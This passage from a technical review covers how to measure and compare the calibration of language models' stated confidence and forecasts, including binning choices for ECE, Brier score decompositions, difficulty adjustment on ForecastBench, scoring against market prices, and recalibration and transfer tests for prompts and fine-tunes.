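When ratings bunch near the top like this, most of the ten equally wide bins are empty or nearly empty, and the ECE depends almost entirely on one or two of them. An analyst can instead use bins with equal numbers of answers, which separate the crowded values better but handle ties poorly. Suppose a calibrated model gives 70 of 100 answers a confidence of 0.95. Ten bins of ten answers would split these 70 into seven arbitrary groups, each with an expected gap between confidence and accuracy of 0.06, compared with 0.02 if all 70 stayed in one group. Keeping ties together leaves fewer bins, and some may be wide enough to hide miscalibration.

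For the same ratings by GPT-5.2 on the general-knowledge questions, Dai and Wang calculated an ECE of 0.082 with ten equally wide bins, 0.102 with twenty, and 0.051 with bins of equal counts. For models that use so few numbers, it is simpler to skip binning and make each stated number its own group. Overconfidence at one stated number then can't cancel out underconfidence at another, and the formula for the expected REL shows how much of the measured REL could come from chance.

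### Does a different scale improve self-knowledge?

Dai and Wang also changed the scale. Models asked for a number from 0 to 73 still gave multiples of five 71% to 83% of the time, although only a fifth of the numbers on that scale are multiples of five. When the scale ran from 60 ("no confidence") to 100, the models' ratings mostly stayed near the top. On a scale from 3 to 38, up to 21% of a model's ratings were clearly outside the permitted range. The models therefore seem to produce familiar numbers partly by default, without fully adjusting to what the scale means.

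The researchers recommend a scale from 0 to 20. They report that every model had its highest ratio of meta-d′ to d′ on this scale. For example, GPT-5.2's ratio rose from 0.92 to 0.95 and LLaMA-4-Maverick's from 0.82 to 0.89. ECE also fell.

Neither result is strong evidence of better self-knowledge. Dai and Wang calculated d′ from confidence and correctness, the same method that led Cacioli to withdraw earlier results. They also counted a rating as high confidence if it was above a fixed share of the scale, such as 90%. At that threshold, only 10 counts on the scale from 0 to 10, 19 and 20 count on the scale from 0 to 20, and 91 to 100 count on the usual scale. The ratio can therefore change just because the threshold falls in a different place relative to the numbers the model uses most. Comparing AUROCs would avoid both problems.

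The improvement in ECE depends on the bins:

| Model and bins | ECE, scale 0–100 | ECE, scale 0–20 | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, equal width | 0.082 | 0.054 | 0.028 |
| GPT-5.2, equal count | 0.051 | 0.048 | 0.003 |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick, equal width | 0.115 | 0.082 | 0.033 |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick, equal count | 0.078 | 0.075 | 0.003 |

About nine-tenths of the improvement disappears with equal-count bins. The scale changes which confidence values the models output, so researchers should use the same scale for all the models they compare. It is still unclear whether the models also get better at assigning lower confidence to their wrong answers than to their right ones.

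### ConfidenceBench

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested the stated confidence of 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in July 2026. The companies have since released stronger models. The test has 200 unpublished questions with four options each. They cover spatial reasoning, precise calculation, the exact words of well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the color of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Each model answered all the questions three times. A volunteer answered them once, with internet access and one minute per question.

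The table shows some of the models that always gave a readable answer. The last two columns are calculated from the published accuracy and Brier score. The baseline is the score the model would have received if it had stated its overall accuracy as its confidence every time.

| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Baseline | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.44 |
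| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.28 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 | 0.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.141 | 0.149 | 0.190 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 | 0.13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 | −0.48 |

The first three have almost the same Brier score, but for different reasons. Gemini 3.1 Pro got more answers right, while the volunteer's confidence better distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

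ffrench-Constant and colleagues use a different baseline, 0.1875, which is the expected score for guessing at random and always stating 25%. Five of the 15 models did worse. But a random guesser is right only 25% of the time, so this baseline has a different base rate from any of the models. Opus 4.1 narrowly missed it, yet did better than if it had always stated its own accuracy.

The ECEs of the best models are close to what chance could produce. A perfectly calibrated model that spread 200 answers evenly over ten bins would have an expected ECE of 0.07, about the same as Opus 4.6's. Opus 4.6 used the whole scale but not evenly, so its chance level is probably lower. Still, a gap of one or two hundredths between two models means little. Repeating the test three times doesn't help much, because the questions are the same each time. Flash-Lite's ECE of 0.344 is far too high to be due to chance.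 Nearly all its ratings were close to 25% or between 80% and 100%, and the high ones were often wrong.

The grouping method also affects the measured difference between models. With ten bins, the ECEs of Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro differed by 0.017. Smoothed ECE, which averages over answers with similar confidence instead of sorting them into bins, was 0.059 for Opus 4.6 and 0.115 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, a difference of 0.056.

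### Comparing models that use the scale differently

Better estimates don't solve every problem, because a model can have a low true calibration error just by never varying its confidence. Chidambaram and Ge (2024) showed this with an image classifier in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*. They measured its accuracy on 10,000 images, then used that accuracy as the confidence for every prediction on 40,000 other images.

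| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original confidence | 85.1% | 0.094 | 0.227 |
| Temperature scaling, a standard recalibration | 85.1% | 0.026 | 0.220 |
| Same confidence for every image | 85.1% | 0.002 | 0.275 |

The constant confidence had by far the lowest ECE but the worst Brier score. Many papers report accuracy and ECE without a proper score, and someone who saw only those two measures would have chosen the constant confidence.

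Chidambaram and Ge therefore recommend choosing a proper score first and reporting it with its matching calibration error. For the Brier score, that is the average squared gap, not the absolute gap used in the ECE. They also propose a calibration-sharpness diagram, which shows the usual reliability curve, how often the model states each confidence, and a band around the curve. The band's width is the part of the score at each confidence level that miscalibration doesn't explain. For a model that always states the same confidence, the diagram shows a wide band and a single peak in the frequency of stated confidence.

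The diagram works best when a model gives a probability for every possible answer. If the model gives only its confidence in its own answer, the band's width is a(1 − a), where a is the accuracy at that confidence, so the band adds no information beyond the curve. The Brier score of that confidence can also mislead. A model that gets every answer wrong and always states 1% scores 0.0001, which is nearly perfect. Chidambaram and Ge warn against relying on this kind of score, and anyone who has only this score should at least report the accuracy next to it.

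Moskvichev and Sejdinovic point out that the ECE weights the gap at each confidence level by how often the model states that level, so it can change even when every gap stays the same. In their example, a model gives some events a probability of 0.3 and the rest 0.6, but all of them have a 50% chance. The ECE is 0.11 if the model states 0.3 for 10% of the events and 0.19 if it does so for 90%.

Their alternative, the conditional kernel calibration error (CKCE), compares the stated probabilities directly with the frequencies at each probability. In this simple case, it adds up the squared gaps for both possible outcomes without weighting them by use:

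CKCE = 2 × 0.2² + 2 × 0.1² = 0.1

The result does not depend on how often the model states each number. When probabilities rarely repeat, the method shares information between nearby values using a kernel, which measures how similar two forecasts are.

Moskvichev and Sejdinovic tested the CKCE on simulated data and image classifiers. They ranked four classifiers by calibration error on 10,000 images, then drew 1,000 random samples of 500 images. The CKCE reproduced the full ranking in 70% of the samples. An older kernel measure, which depends on how often a model states each probability, did so in just over half. In a simulation where the mix of cases changed but the miscalibration at each stated probability did not, the CKCE stayed stable while the ECE varied.

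That simulation reflects the method's main assumption. When a language model moves to harder questions, its accuracy at a stated 90% may well fall, and then the CKCE will change too. The estimate also still depends somewhat on how often a model states each value, because it shrinks the gaps at rare values to limit noise. With the paper's settings, 1,000 cases and no sharing between values, a gap at a value the model states 5% of the time is shrunk to about a fifth of its size.

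Even a perfect CKCE would measure something different from the ECE. The ECE gives more weight to the confidence values a model states most often, which suits operators because those are the values they see most. A researcher who wants to know whether 90% confidence corresponds to the same accuracy in two models needs a comparison that doesn't depend on how often each model states it. The researcher still needs enough answers at that confidence from both models, and no measure can make up for having too few if one model almost never states it.

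## How can forecasters be compared when they answered different questions?

When two models forecast the same events, UNC is the same for both and cancels when the analyst subtracts one Brier score from the other:

Brier score of A − Brier score of B = (REL_A − REL_B) − (RES_A − RES_B)

When models answer the same questions, UNC is the same for all of them, so any difference in their scores must come from calibration, resolution or both. (This isn't true of self-reports, where UNC depends on each model's accuracy.) But forecasting benchmarks often have to compare models released years apart, and a newer model's training data may include the outcomes of the old questions.

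### Paired differences

Shared questions also make a comparison more precise. The analyst subtracts one model's squared error from the other's on each question, then averages these paired differences. Suppose A gives an event 70%, B gives it 60%, and the true probability is 60%. If the event happens, the squared errors are 0.09 and 0.16. If it doesn't, they are 0.49 and 0.36. Both errors are larger when the event doesn't happen, so much of the luck cancels in the difference. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, derive its variance for an event with true probability q:

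variance of the difference = 4q(1 − q)(p_A − p_B)²

The standard deviation here is 0.098. If A and B had forecast two separate events of this kind, the standard deviation would be 0.219, and the analyst would need five times as many questions from each model to get the same precision.

Analysts can get a confidence interval by resampling the questions many times and recalculating the average difference each time. FutureSearch, a company that tests forecasting systems on past events, uses this method. It warns that an interval around one system's Brier score depends more on the difficulty of the questions than on the system.

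In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Kevin Murphy (2026) found that question difficulty accounted for 62% of the variation in performance on ForecastBench questions. He compared his own forecasting agent, BLF, with systems that had each answered only one of two question sets. Higher scores below are better, and always saying 50% scores 50.

| System | Its score | BLF, both sets | BLF, same set | Gap before and after matching |
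|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 (October set only) | 70.5 | 73.3 | 71.9 | 2.8, then 1.4 |
| Foresight-32B (November set only) | 69.3 | 73.3 | 74.9 | 4.0, then 5.6 |

The overall scores understated Grok's skill because it had answered harder questions, and overstated Foresight's because it had answered easier ones. After matching, BLF's lead over Grok was no longer distinguishable from chance.

### When models skip questions

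Models sometimes leave questions unanswered, and the ones they skip are often not random. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) asked agents 287 questions about events after July 1, 2026. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol declined some, mostly about politics, and the researchers scored each run only on the questions it answered. If political questions are unusually hard, declining them improves a model's average score.

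Keeping only the questions that both models answered removes this mismatch, but the result still depends on which questions a model declines. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, A's Brier score would be better than B's by 0.04 on 60 and worse by 0.06 on the other 40. If A declines those 40, it leads by 0.04 on the shared questions, although the models would have tied on all 100. If a server failure had instead removed 40 questions at random, the shared questions would still be a fair sample of the full set.

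Counting missing forecasts as 50% can also mix forecasting ability with the ability to finish the task. In an early experiment with the model Kimi K2.5, Kevin Murphy found large gains from having the agent keep a running summary of its beliefs. But the agent submitted a forecast on 82.4% of market questions with the summary and only 6.2% without it. Failed runs with the summary kept their latest estimate, while those without it counted as 50%. Murphy left the results out because of this mixing.

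Forecasts of the same event aren't comparable either if one model made its forecast much later than the other. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) reports that Brier scores generally improved as events approached resolution. Several leading models beat the market price far in advance, but the market did better near the end. The researchers excluded forecasts from the last three hours because those depend mainly on who has the latest news.

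### How ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty

ForecastBench gives forecasters 500 questions per round. Half come from prediction platforms and half from data series such as stock prices. To compare forecasters who took part in different rounds, it estimates how hard each question was. For the data questions, it uses a two-way fixed effects model, which assumes that

squared error = forecaster effect + question effect + noise

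The analyst estimates all the effects together and subtracts each question's effect from the errors on that question. The analyst then averages each forecaster's adjusted errors and adds back the mean question effect.

Take two forecasters and three questions, with only Question 2 in common:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Raw Brier score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's squared error | 0.09 | 0.25 | – | 0.170 | 0.307 |
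| B's squared error | – | 0.16 | 0.49 | 0.325 | 0.217 |
| Question effect | 0.045 | 0.205 | 0.535 | | |

On Question 2, A's error is 0.09 larger than B's, so the model gives A an effect of +0.045 and B one of −0.045. Subtracting these from the errors gives the question effects, whose mean is 0.262. Adding that mean to the forecaster effects gives adjusted scores of 0.307 for A and 0.217 for B. A had the better raw score but ranks below B after adjustment, because the model estimates that Question 1 was easy and Question 3 was hard. With only two forecasters, the gap between their adjusted scores always equals the average difference between their errors on the questions both answered, which here is only Question 2.

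For market questions, the main leaderboard measures difficulty by the squared error of the market price, as Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain in *How well can large language models predict the future?* Suppose the market prices were 20%, 40% and 40%, and only the third event happened. The difficulties are then 0.04, 0.16 and 0.36, and the adjusted scores are 0.257 for A and 0.252 for B. The gap shrinks from 0.09 to 0.005 because this method uses all three questions but relies on the market to measure their difficulty.

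### The Brier Index

In March 2026, the ForecastBench leaderboard began to show adjusted scores as a Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds introduced in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*:

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100%

A perfect forecaster gets an index of 100%, and someone who always says 50% gets 50%. When the index was introduced, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.086 and an index of 70.6%, while the best models had 0.103 and 67.9%. The index isn't the percentage of correct answers. The same improvement in Brier score raises the index more when the score is already good. Going from 0.25 to 0.24 adds 1.0 point, while going from 0.05 to 0.04 adds 2.4.

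Kučinskas and colleagues first described the index as strictly proper, but the Forecasting Research Institute corrected this after a reader pointed out the error. On a single question, someone who believes an event has a 70% chance can expect an index of 58% by forecasting 70%, but an index of 70% by forecasting 100%. Ranking forecasters by index gives the same order as ranking them by Brier score if the analyst averages the squared errors before taking the square root.

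Averaging two indices can rank forecasters differently than averaging the underlying Brier scores. A forecaster with Brier scores of 0.04 on market questions and 0.16 on data questions has the same average Brier score as one who scores 0.10 on both, but a higher average index (70% versus 68.4%).

### Where the adjustment fails

The fixed effects model can compare forecasters with no questions in common only through others who overlap with both. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, shared no questions with the superforecasters, who took part in July 2024. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that comparing the two relies entirely on extrapolation through other models. Good Judgment, which sells human forecasting services, raises the same objection in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*. Each intermediate model adds noise, and the comparison assumes that its skill stayed constant even though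 its knowledge becomes more outdated every month. Using market prices avoids the need for intermediate models, but works only if the markets are equally good in every round.

Both methods also assume that a hard question adds the same amount to everyone's error. This is false for a forecaster who always says 50%, because their squared error is 0.25 on every question. If easy questions have a difficulty of 0.05 and hard ones 0.30, with a mean of 0.175, this forecaster's adjusted score is 0.375 on the easy questions and 0.125 on the hard ones.

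*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, tests the assumption on 423,396 market forecasts from ForecastBench. On questions where the market's squared error was 0.10 higher, the average forecaster's was only about 0.067 higher, so forecasters tend to look better relative to the market on questions that the market got badly wrong. The average forecaster also compared best with the market when the price was close to 50%. Reweighting the superforecasters' questions to match the whole pool had little effect, changing their score relative to the market from −0.0173 to −0.0179.

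With fixed effects, a forecaster's score also depends on which other forecasters are included. Suppose a third forecaster, C, joins the example and says 40% on Questions 1 and 3, for squared errors of 0.16 and 0.36. A did better than C by 0.07 on Question 1, and C did better than B by 0.13 on Question 3, which suggests that A is better than B by 0.20. The model gives this indirect evidence half the weight of the direct comparison on Question 2. The estimated gap changes from 0.09 in B's favor to 0.007 in A's favor, although neither A nor B changed a forecast.

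Market-based difficulties don't depend on the other entrants, but the index still changes when new questions change the mean difficulty. According to Dominus, the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6 between April and August 2026, even though their forecasts and their score relative to the market stayed the same. The mean difficulty had risen by more than a third since March. Readers can compare two forecasters' indices from the same day, but not an index from April with one from August.

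### Market prices, crowds and standardized scores

Analysts can report a forecaster's advantage over a baseline on the same questions instead of adding back a mean. If the baseline is the market price, a forecaster who copies it scores zero. Dominus found that 442 of 527 ForecastBench entries did significantly worse than the price on the day forecasts were due, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests.

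ForecastBench shows many forecasters a price from ten days before the due date but scores them against a later price. On 3,175 questions, the earlier price had a Brier score of 0.084 and the later one 0.077, so a forecaster that copied the earlier price would appear to have negative skill.

A model can also look like a good forecaster by copying the market prices in its prompts. Bastani and colleagues found a correlation of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's forecasts and the prices it was given. Subtracting the market's score doesn't solve this. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) shows that when forecasters answer the same questions, subtracting each one's Brier score from the market's leaves their ranking unchanged, because the market's score is the same for all of them. A model that copies the price closely can therefore still rank above one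 that adds new information but makes larger errors.

Vaticinus Research, whose authors also develop forecasting systems, instead measured how much adding the forecast improves a statistical model that already uses the price. Across 25 ForecastBench rounds from 2024 to 2026, leading language models improved the fit by only about 0.001 natural-log units per question, with no upward trend. Superforecasters improved it by about 0.09, but this was measured in only one round. Agents that could search and use tools did somewhat better than the other models, though that result was fragile.

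If a question has no market, the median forecast of a crowd can serve as the baseline. A fixed crowd is best, because the median forecast of the other contestants gets harder to beat when stronger models enter.

Some analysts also standardize scores by subtracting the mean error on a question and dividing by the standard deviation across forecasters. This rewards dishonest forecasts. Suppose three other forecasters give an event 10%, 20% and 30%. Their squared errors have a standard deviation of 0.033 if it doesn't happen and 0.131 if it does, so an error counts four times as much when the event doesn't happen. Someone who believes the true chance is 20% would get the best expected score by forecasting 6%.

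### Splitting an advantage over the market

Foresight Arena scores AI agents on Polymarket questions by their advantage over the market price, which Nechepurenko and Shuvalov call the Alpha Score. UNC cancels again, so the advantage splits into two parts:

Alpha Score = (RES_agent − RES_market) + (REL_market − REL_agent)

The first part is the resolution gain. The second is the reliability gap, which is positive when the agent is better calibrated than the market. The table shows two agents from a simulation, each with about 350 forecasts.

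| | REL | RES | Resolution gain | Reliability gap | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market | 0.0079 | 0.0581 | – | – | – |
| Agent 1 | 0.0107 | 0.0653 | +0.0072 | −0.0028 | +0.0044 |
| Agent 2 | 0.0051 | 0.0587 | +0.0006 | +0.0028 | +0.0034 |

Agent 1 beats the market because it separates events better, although it is less well calibrated. Agent 2 has almost the same resolution as the market and wins through better calibration. (Agent 1's actual Alpha Score was 0.0049, and the difference comes from binning.)

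A difficulty-adjusted Brier score would rank Agent 1 above Agent 2, even though Agent 2 is better calibrated. The adjustment only corrects for differences between question sets, so the score still combines calibration with resolution. Analysts can use it to compare overall accuracy but not calibration. To compare calibration, they have to use the individual probabilities and outcomes, preferably on shared questions.

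Neither simulated advantage was statistically significant. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that if agents depart from the market price by 15 percentage points, detecting an advantage of 0.02 takes about 350 questions and detecting one of 0.01 takes about 1,400. Even an advantage of 0.02 would be large, since an agent whose probability was exactly right every time it disagreed with the market by 15 points would have an expected advantage of only 0.15² = 0.0225.

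### Are the models in Prophet Arena better calibrated than the market?

Prophet Arena, the benchmark that Yang, Mahns and colleagues describe, is a useful test case. In October 2025, it covered 1,367 events from the prediction market Kalshi, about three-quarters of them in sports. Each event had one or more yes-or-no markets, such as one for each team that might win a title. The models received news reports and the current market prices.

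| | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.184 | 0.042 |
| Market price | 0.187 | 0.069 |
| Grok 4 | 0.189 | 0.043 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 | 0.041 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 | 0.067 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.219 | 0.060 |

All five models had a lower ECE than the market, and the researchers conclude that the models were better calibrated. But if a model has about the same Brier score as the market and a lower REL, its resolution must be lower too.

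The study doesn't give REL for these models, but with the same bins and weights, REL can't be smaller than the square of the ECE. That minimum, used as a rough estimate of REL, is 0.0018 for GPT-5 and 0.0048 for the market. The difference of 0.003 accounts for GPT-5's entire lead in Brier score, so by this estimate GPT-5 has no advantage in resolution. By the same calculation, Claude Sonnet 4's resolution is about 0.010 lower than the market's.

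These estimates are especially rough because the two published scores use different weights. The Brier score weights every event equally, while the ECE weights every market equally, so an event with 100 possible winners counts once in the Brier score but 100 times in the ECE. There were 72,136 markets, or about 53 per event, so events with many options could dominate the ECE.

The ECE also depends on how often a forecaster uses each part of the scale, as in Moskvichev and Sejdinovic's example, and that alone could produce a gap of this size. If the model and the market were both off by 0.10 at extreme probabilities and by 0.02 otherwise, but 60% of the market's forecasts were extreme and only 28% of the model's were, the market's ECE would be 0.068 and the model's 0.042. These are close to the published values for the market and GPT-5.

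The researchers found that models were more cautious than the market, especially when the market was nearly certain. But their graphs include only markets that resolved "yes", so they can't show whether the models moved their forecasts toward the middle or simply gave lower probabilities to everything. The main reliability diagrams show how often the models used each probability range, but only for two of the 23 models, OpenAI's o3 and the one with the worst ECE.

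To show that a model is better calibrated than the market, the researchers would need to publish these distributions for both, using all markets and the same weights. Within the same ranges, the model's stated probabilities would have to be closer to the observed frequencies than the market's, by more than chance could explain. Because markets on the same event are related, the analysis should resample whole events.

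Recalibrating the market prices would be a further check. If the recalibrated prices also had an ECE of about 0.04 on new events, a model that saw the prices could have matched that ECE without judging any individual event.

### Tournaments with mixed topics

Even when everyone answers the same questions, Murphy's decomposition is hard to apply to a tournament that covers elections, wars and stock prices. Some questions stay open for days and others for months, and the choice of which outcome to call positive is often arbitrary. *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* (Merkle and Hartman, 2018) adapts the decomposition to a US intelligence tournament in which competitors updated their forecasts daily.

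They give each daily forecast a weight so that every question counts equally:

weight = 1/(number of questions × days the question was open)

If one question is open for two days and another for eight, each forecast on the first gets a weight of 1/4 and each forecast on the second gets 1/16. REL and RES then use total weights and weighted frequencies instead of counts.

To deal with arbitrary outcomes, the researchers randomly reorder the answer options of each question, calculate the decomposition, and average the results over many repetitions. For a yes-or-no question, this means swapping "yes" and "no" half the time. The table shows their results for four forecasting systems on 76 questions. The scores add the errors for all answer options, so they are higher than ordinary Brier scores.

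| | REL | RES | UNC | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 0.198 | 0.607 | 0.769 | 0.359 |
| System 2 | 0.149 | 0.597 | 0.769 | 0.321 |
| System 3 | 0.138 | 0.573 | 0.769 | 0.334 |
| System 4 | 0.136 | 0.553 | 0.769 | 0.351 |

System 2 had the best overall score, although it did not rank first on calibration or resolution. System 4 was the best calibrated but came third overall, and System 1 had the highest resolution but the worst overall score.

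Randomly swapping the labels changes what REL and RES mean. If all questions are yes-or-no, the base rate becomes about 50%, whatever share of the events happened. Suppose a forecaster gives 10% to every event, and 10% of them happen. Before the swaps, RES is 0 and UNC is 0.09. Afterward, half the forecasts are 10% and half are 90%, so RES is 0.16 and UNC is 0.25. The Brier score is still 0.09, but knowing that the events were rare now counts as resolution.

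The swaps can also hide a tendency to overestimate events. If a forecaster says 30% for events that happen 20% of the time and 70% for events that happen 60% of the time, REL is 0.01. After the swaps, half the outcomes in the 30% group happen 20% of the time and half happen 40% of the time, so the group looks perfectly calibrated. The same happens in the 70% group, and REL falls to zero. This matters for language models, which often overestimate rare events. Merkle and Hartman mention an alternative, always treating a change from the status quo as the positive outcome, which avoids the problem for many questions.

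The method still requires every competitor to forecast the same questions at the same times. If some forecasts are missing, the analyst has to compare only the shared questions, fill in the gaps, or use a statistical model that allows for them.

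## Has a new prompt or fine-tune improved the forecasts or only shifted the confidence?

A developer can test a new prompt or fine-tune (further training for a task) by giving the old and new versions of the model the same questions. If the new version has a better Brier score, its forecasts may contain more information about the individual cases, or they may contain the same information expressed as better-calibrated probabilities.

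### Three kinds of change

A new prompt or fine-tune can move all probabilities up or down, stretch them toward 0 and 1 (or compress them toward the middle), or add information about individual cases. Suppose a model forecasts 100 events, of which 20 happen. It gives a probability of 0.3 to 50 events, of which 5 happen, and 0.5 to the other 50, of which 15 happen. The table compares this model with three altered versions.

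| Version | Stated | Observed | REL | RES | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.3 and 0.5 | 10% and 30% | 0.040 | 0.010 | 0.66 | 0.190 |
| Lowered | 0.1 and 0.3 | 10% and 30% | 0 | 0.010 | 0.66 | 0.150 |
| Stretched | 0.2 and 0.6 | 10% and 30% | 0.050 | 0.010 | 0.66 | 0.200 |
| Better informed | 0.3 and 0.5 | 4% and 36% | 0.044 | 0.026 | 0.75 | 0.178 |

Lowering or stretching the forecasts changes only REL, because every event stays in its group and the groups stay in the same order. The better informed version gives its higher number to 18 of the 20 events that happen, up from 15, so RES and AUROC rise. But the lowered version has the best Brier score, even though it is no better than the original at distinguishing events that happen from those that don't.

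Too much compression can destroy information. If a model's only forecasts are 0.3 and 0.5, rounding both to 0.4 gives it a RES of zero. With fixed bins, a harmless shift can also change RES slightly by moving forecasts across a bin edge, so AUROC is the safer check.

### When most outcomes are No

If a model's forecasts average m and a share b of the events happen, subtracting m − b from every forecast improves the Brier score by (m − b)². In the example, the forecasts average 0.4 and the base rate is 0.2, so the gain is 0.04. A model trained on questions that mostly resolve "no" can learn to lower its forecasts and get this gain without analyzing individual questions any better. If the test questions come from the same source, they will also mostly resolve "no", and the lower forecasts will be better calibrated on them.

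An intervention can also add information while making the score worse. *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) tested two small models with and without retrieved news articles on 500 questions, 15% of which resolved "yes". The last column below is the squared difference between the mean forecast and 0.15.

| Model and input | Mean forecast | AUROC | Brier score | Squared bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, no articles | 0.33 | 0.707 | 0.159 | 0.032 |
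| Qwen, articles | 0.49 | 0.722 | 0.250 | 0.116 |
| Qwen, articles and calibration prompt | 0.39 | 0.744 | 0.184 | 0.058 |
| Hermes, no articles | 0.42 | 0.719 | 0.192 | 0.073 |
| Hermes, articles | 0.48 | 0.750 | 0.226 | 0.109 |

The articles raised the AUROC of both models, but they also raised the average forecast. For Qwen, the higher average accounts for 0.083 of the 0.091 increase in Brier score. For Hermes, it accounts for slightly more than the whole increase. The calibration prompt then lowered Qwen's Brier score by 0.066, of which 0.058 came from lowering the average forecast. Only about 75 of the events happened, so the differences in AUROC could be due to chance. Every version still did worse than a constant forecast of 15%, which scores 0.127.

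### The recalibration test

To find out what remains of a gain once the numbers are equally well chosen, an analyst can recalibrate both versions:

1. Split the questions at random into two halves.
2. For each version, fit a recalibration map on one half and apply it to the other, then swap the halves.
3. Compare the recalibrated forecasts question by question.

A common map is Platt scaling, which works with log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)):

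recalibrated log-odds = A × stated log-odds + B

B moves all forecasts up or down. A stretches them if it is above 1 and compresses them if it is between 0 and 1. The fitted values therefore also show how each version's forecasts were miscalibrated.

In the example, perfect recalibration would give the original, lowered and stretched versions the same score, 0.150, and the better informed version 0.134. The lowered version would lose its lead to the better informed one. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* proves that RES equals the variance of the recalibrated forecasts, so the version whose forecasts vary more after recalibration has the better recalibrated score.

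*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to a fine-tune. Models read up to 16 experimental results and estimated the probability that a related biological hypothesis was true, such as that a certain drug raises the activity of a certain gene. The researchers trained the open model Qwen3 with the Brier score as its reward, once with written reasoning and once without, and tested it on 6,000 new hypotheses.

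| Model | Brier score | REL | RES | AUROC | Recalibrated Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, no reasoning | 0.334 | 0.110 | 0.025 | 0.66 | 0.232 |
| The same, trained | 0.193 | 0.002 | 0.058 | 0.77 | 0.192 |
| Qwen3, reasoning | 0.297 | 0.083 | 0.034 | 0.70 | 0.215 |
| The same, trained | 0.207 | 0.002 | 0.045 | 0.73 | 0.206 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.288 | 0.083 | 0.043 | 0.74 | 0.206 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 0.079 | 0.050 | 0.75 | 0.200 |

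Without reasoning, training improved the Brier score by 0.140, and 0.040 of that gain remained after recalibration. With reasoning, only 0.009 of the 0.090 gain remained. The trained reasoning model beat Claude Opus 5 by 0.070 on the original scores but scored slightly worse after recalibration.

The untrained models' forecasts were too low on average. But the researchers had deliberately balanced the test so that half the hypotheses were true, although the data they drew on were not balanced. If most such hypotheses are false in practice, low forecasts may be less wrong there than on the test.

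Analysts need to recalibrate every version, including the trained ones. A third trained version, which outputs a number directly instead of writing one, had a smoothed calibration error of 0.066 before recalibration and 0.021 after. The recalibrated GPT-5.6 Sol had an error of 0.024, so the trained version would look worse if only GPT-5.6 Sol were recalibrated.

A prompt can improve calibration while making forecasts less informative. When Igoe and colleagues told models to start from a prior of 0.5, calibration improved modestly but discrimination got worse.

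*Evaluating language models as risk scores* (Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) reported the same trade-off earlier on census questions, such as whether a person earned more than $50,000. Asking chat models for a numeric probability gave much better calibration than reading token probabilities, but slightly worse discrimination.

If a gain disappears after recalibration, the new version has no more information than the old one, and anyone with enough past outcomes could have got the same gain by recalibrating the old version. The gain may still matter to users who don't have those outcomes, such as a laboratory with a new type of experiment. It also matters to anyone who acts on the stated probabilities. In the example, someone who prepares for every event with a probability above 20% would prepare for all 100 events with the original version but only 50 with the lowered one. The gain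 doesn't help users who only need a ranking, just as recalibration did not let models safely answer more questions in African languages.

### The transfer test

A second test is to run the versions on questions with a different base rate. Suppose half the events in the new set happen, and each of the four versions gives its higher number to the same share of events that happen, and the same share of events that don't, as before.

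| Version | Brier score, 20% happen | Brier score, 50% happen |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.190 | 0.235 |
| Lowered | 0.150 | 0.308 |
| Stretched | 0.200 | 0.230 |
| Better informed | 0.178 | 0.214 |

The lowered version goes from best to worst and now scores worse than a constant forecast of 50%. The better-informed version beats the original on both sets.

An easy way to change the base rate is to also ask each question in reverse. If 20% of bills pass, the reversed question has a base rate of 80%. A model that has learned to lower every forecast might give 0.3 to "Will the bill pass?" and 0.4 to "Will the bill fail to pass?", although the two forecasts should add up to 1.

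Igoe and colleagues trained the direct-output version on two areas of biology and tested it on a third. It kept 58% to 86% of the improvement in REL but essentially none of the improvement in RES. The model had learned which numbers to use, but not how to judge hypotheses in the new area. In each of the three areas, however, half the hypotheses were true, which Igoe and colleagues acknowledge may be why calibration transferred. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a survey by Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), lists calibration under changed conditions among the field's open needs.

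### How far should forecasts move when the base rate changes?

Let f₁(p) be the share of positive cases that receive the forecast p, and f₀(p) the share of negative cases that do. If the base rate is b, then among cases given p,

odds of a positive outcome = b/(1 − b) × f₁(p)/f₀(p)

Now suppose the base rate changes to b′ but the model distributes its forecasts as before within each outcome. The second factor stays the same, so

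new odds = old odds × [b′/(1 − b′)] / [b/(1 − b)]

Taking logarithms gives

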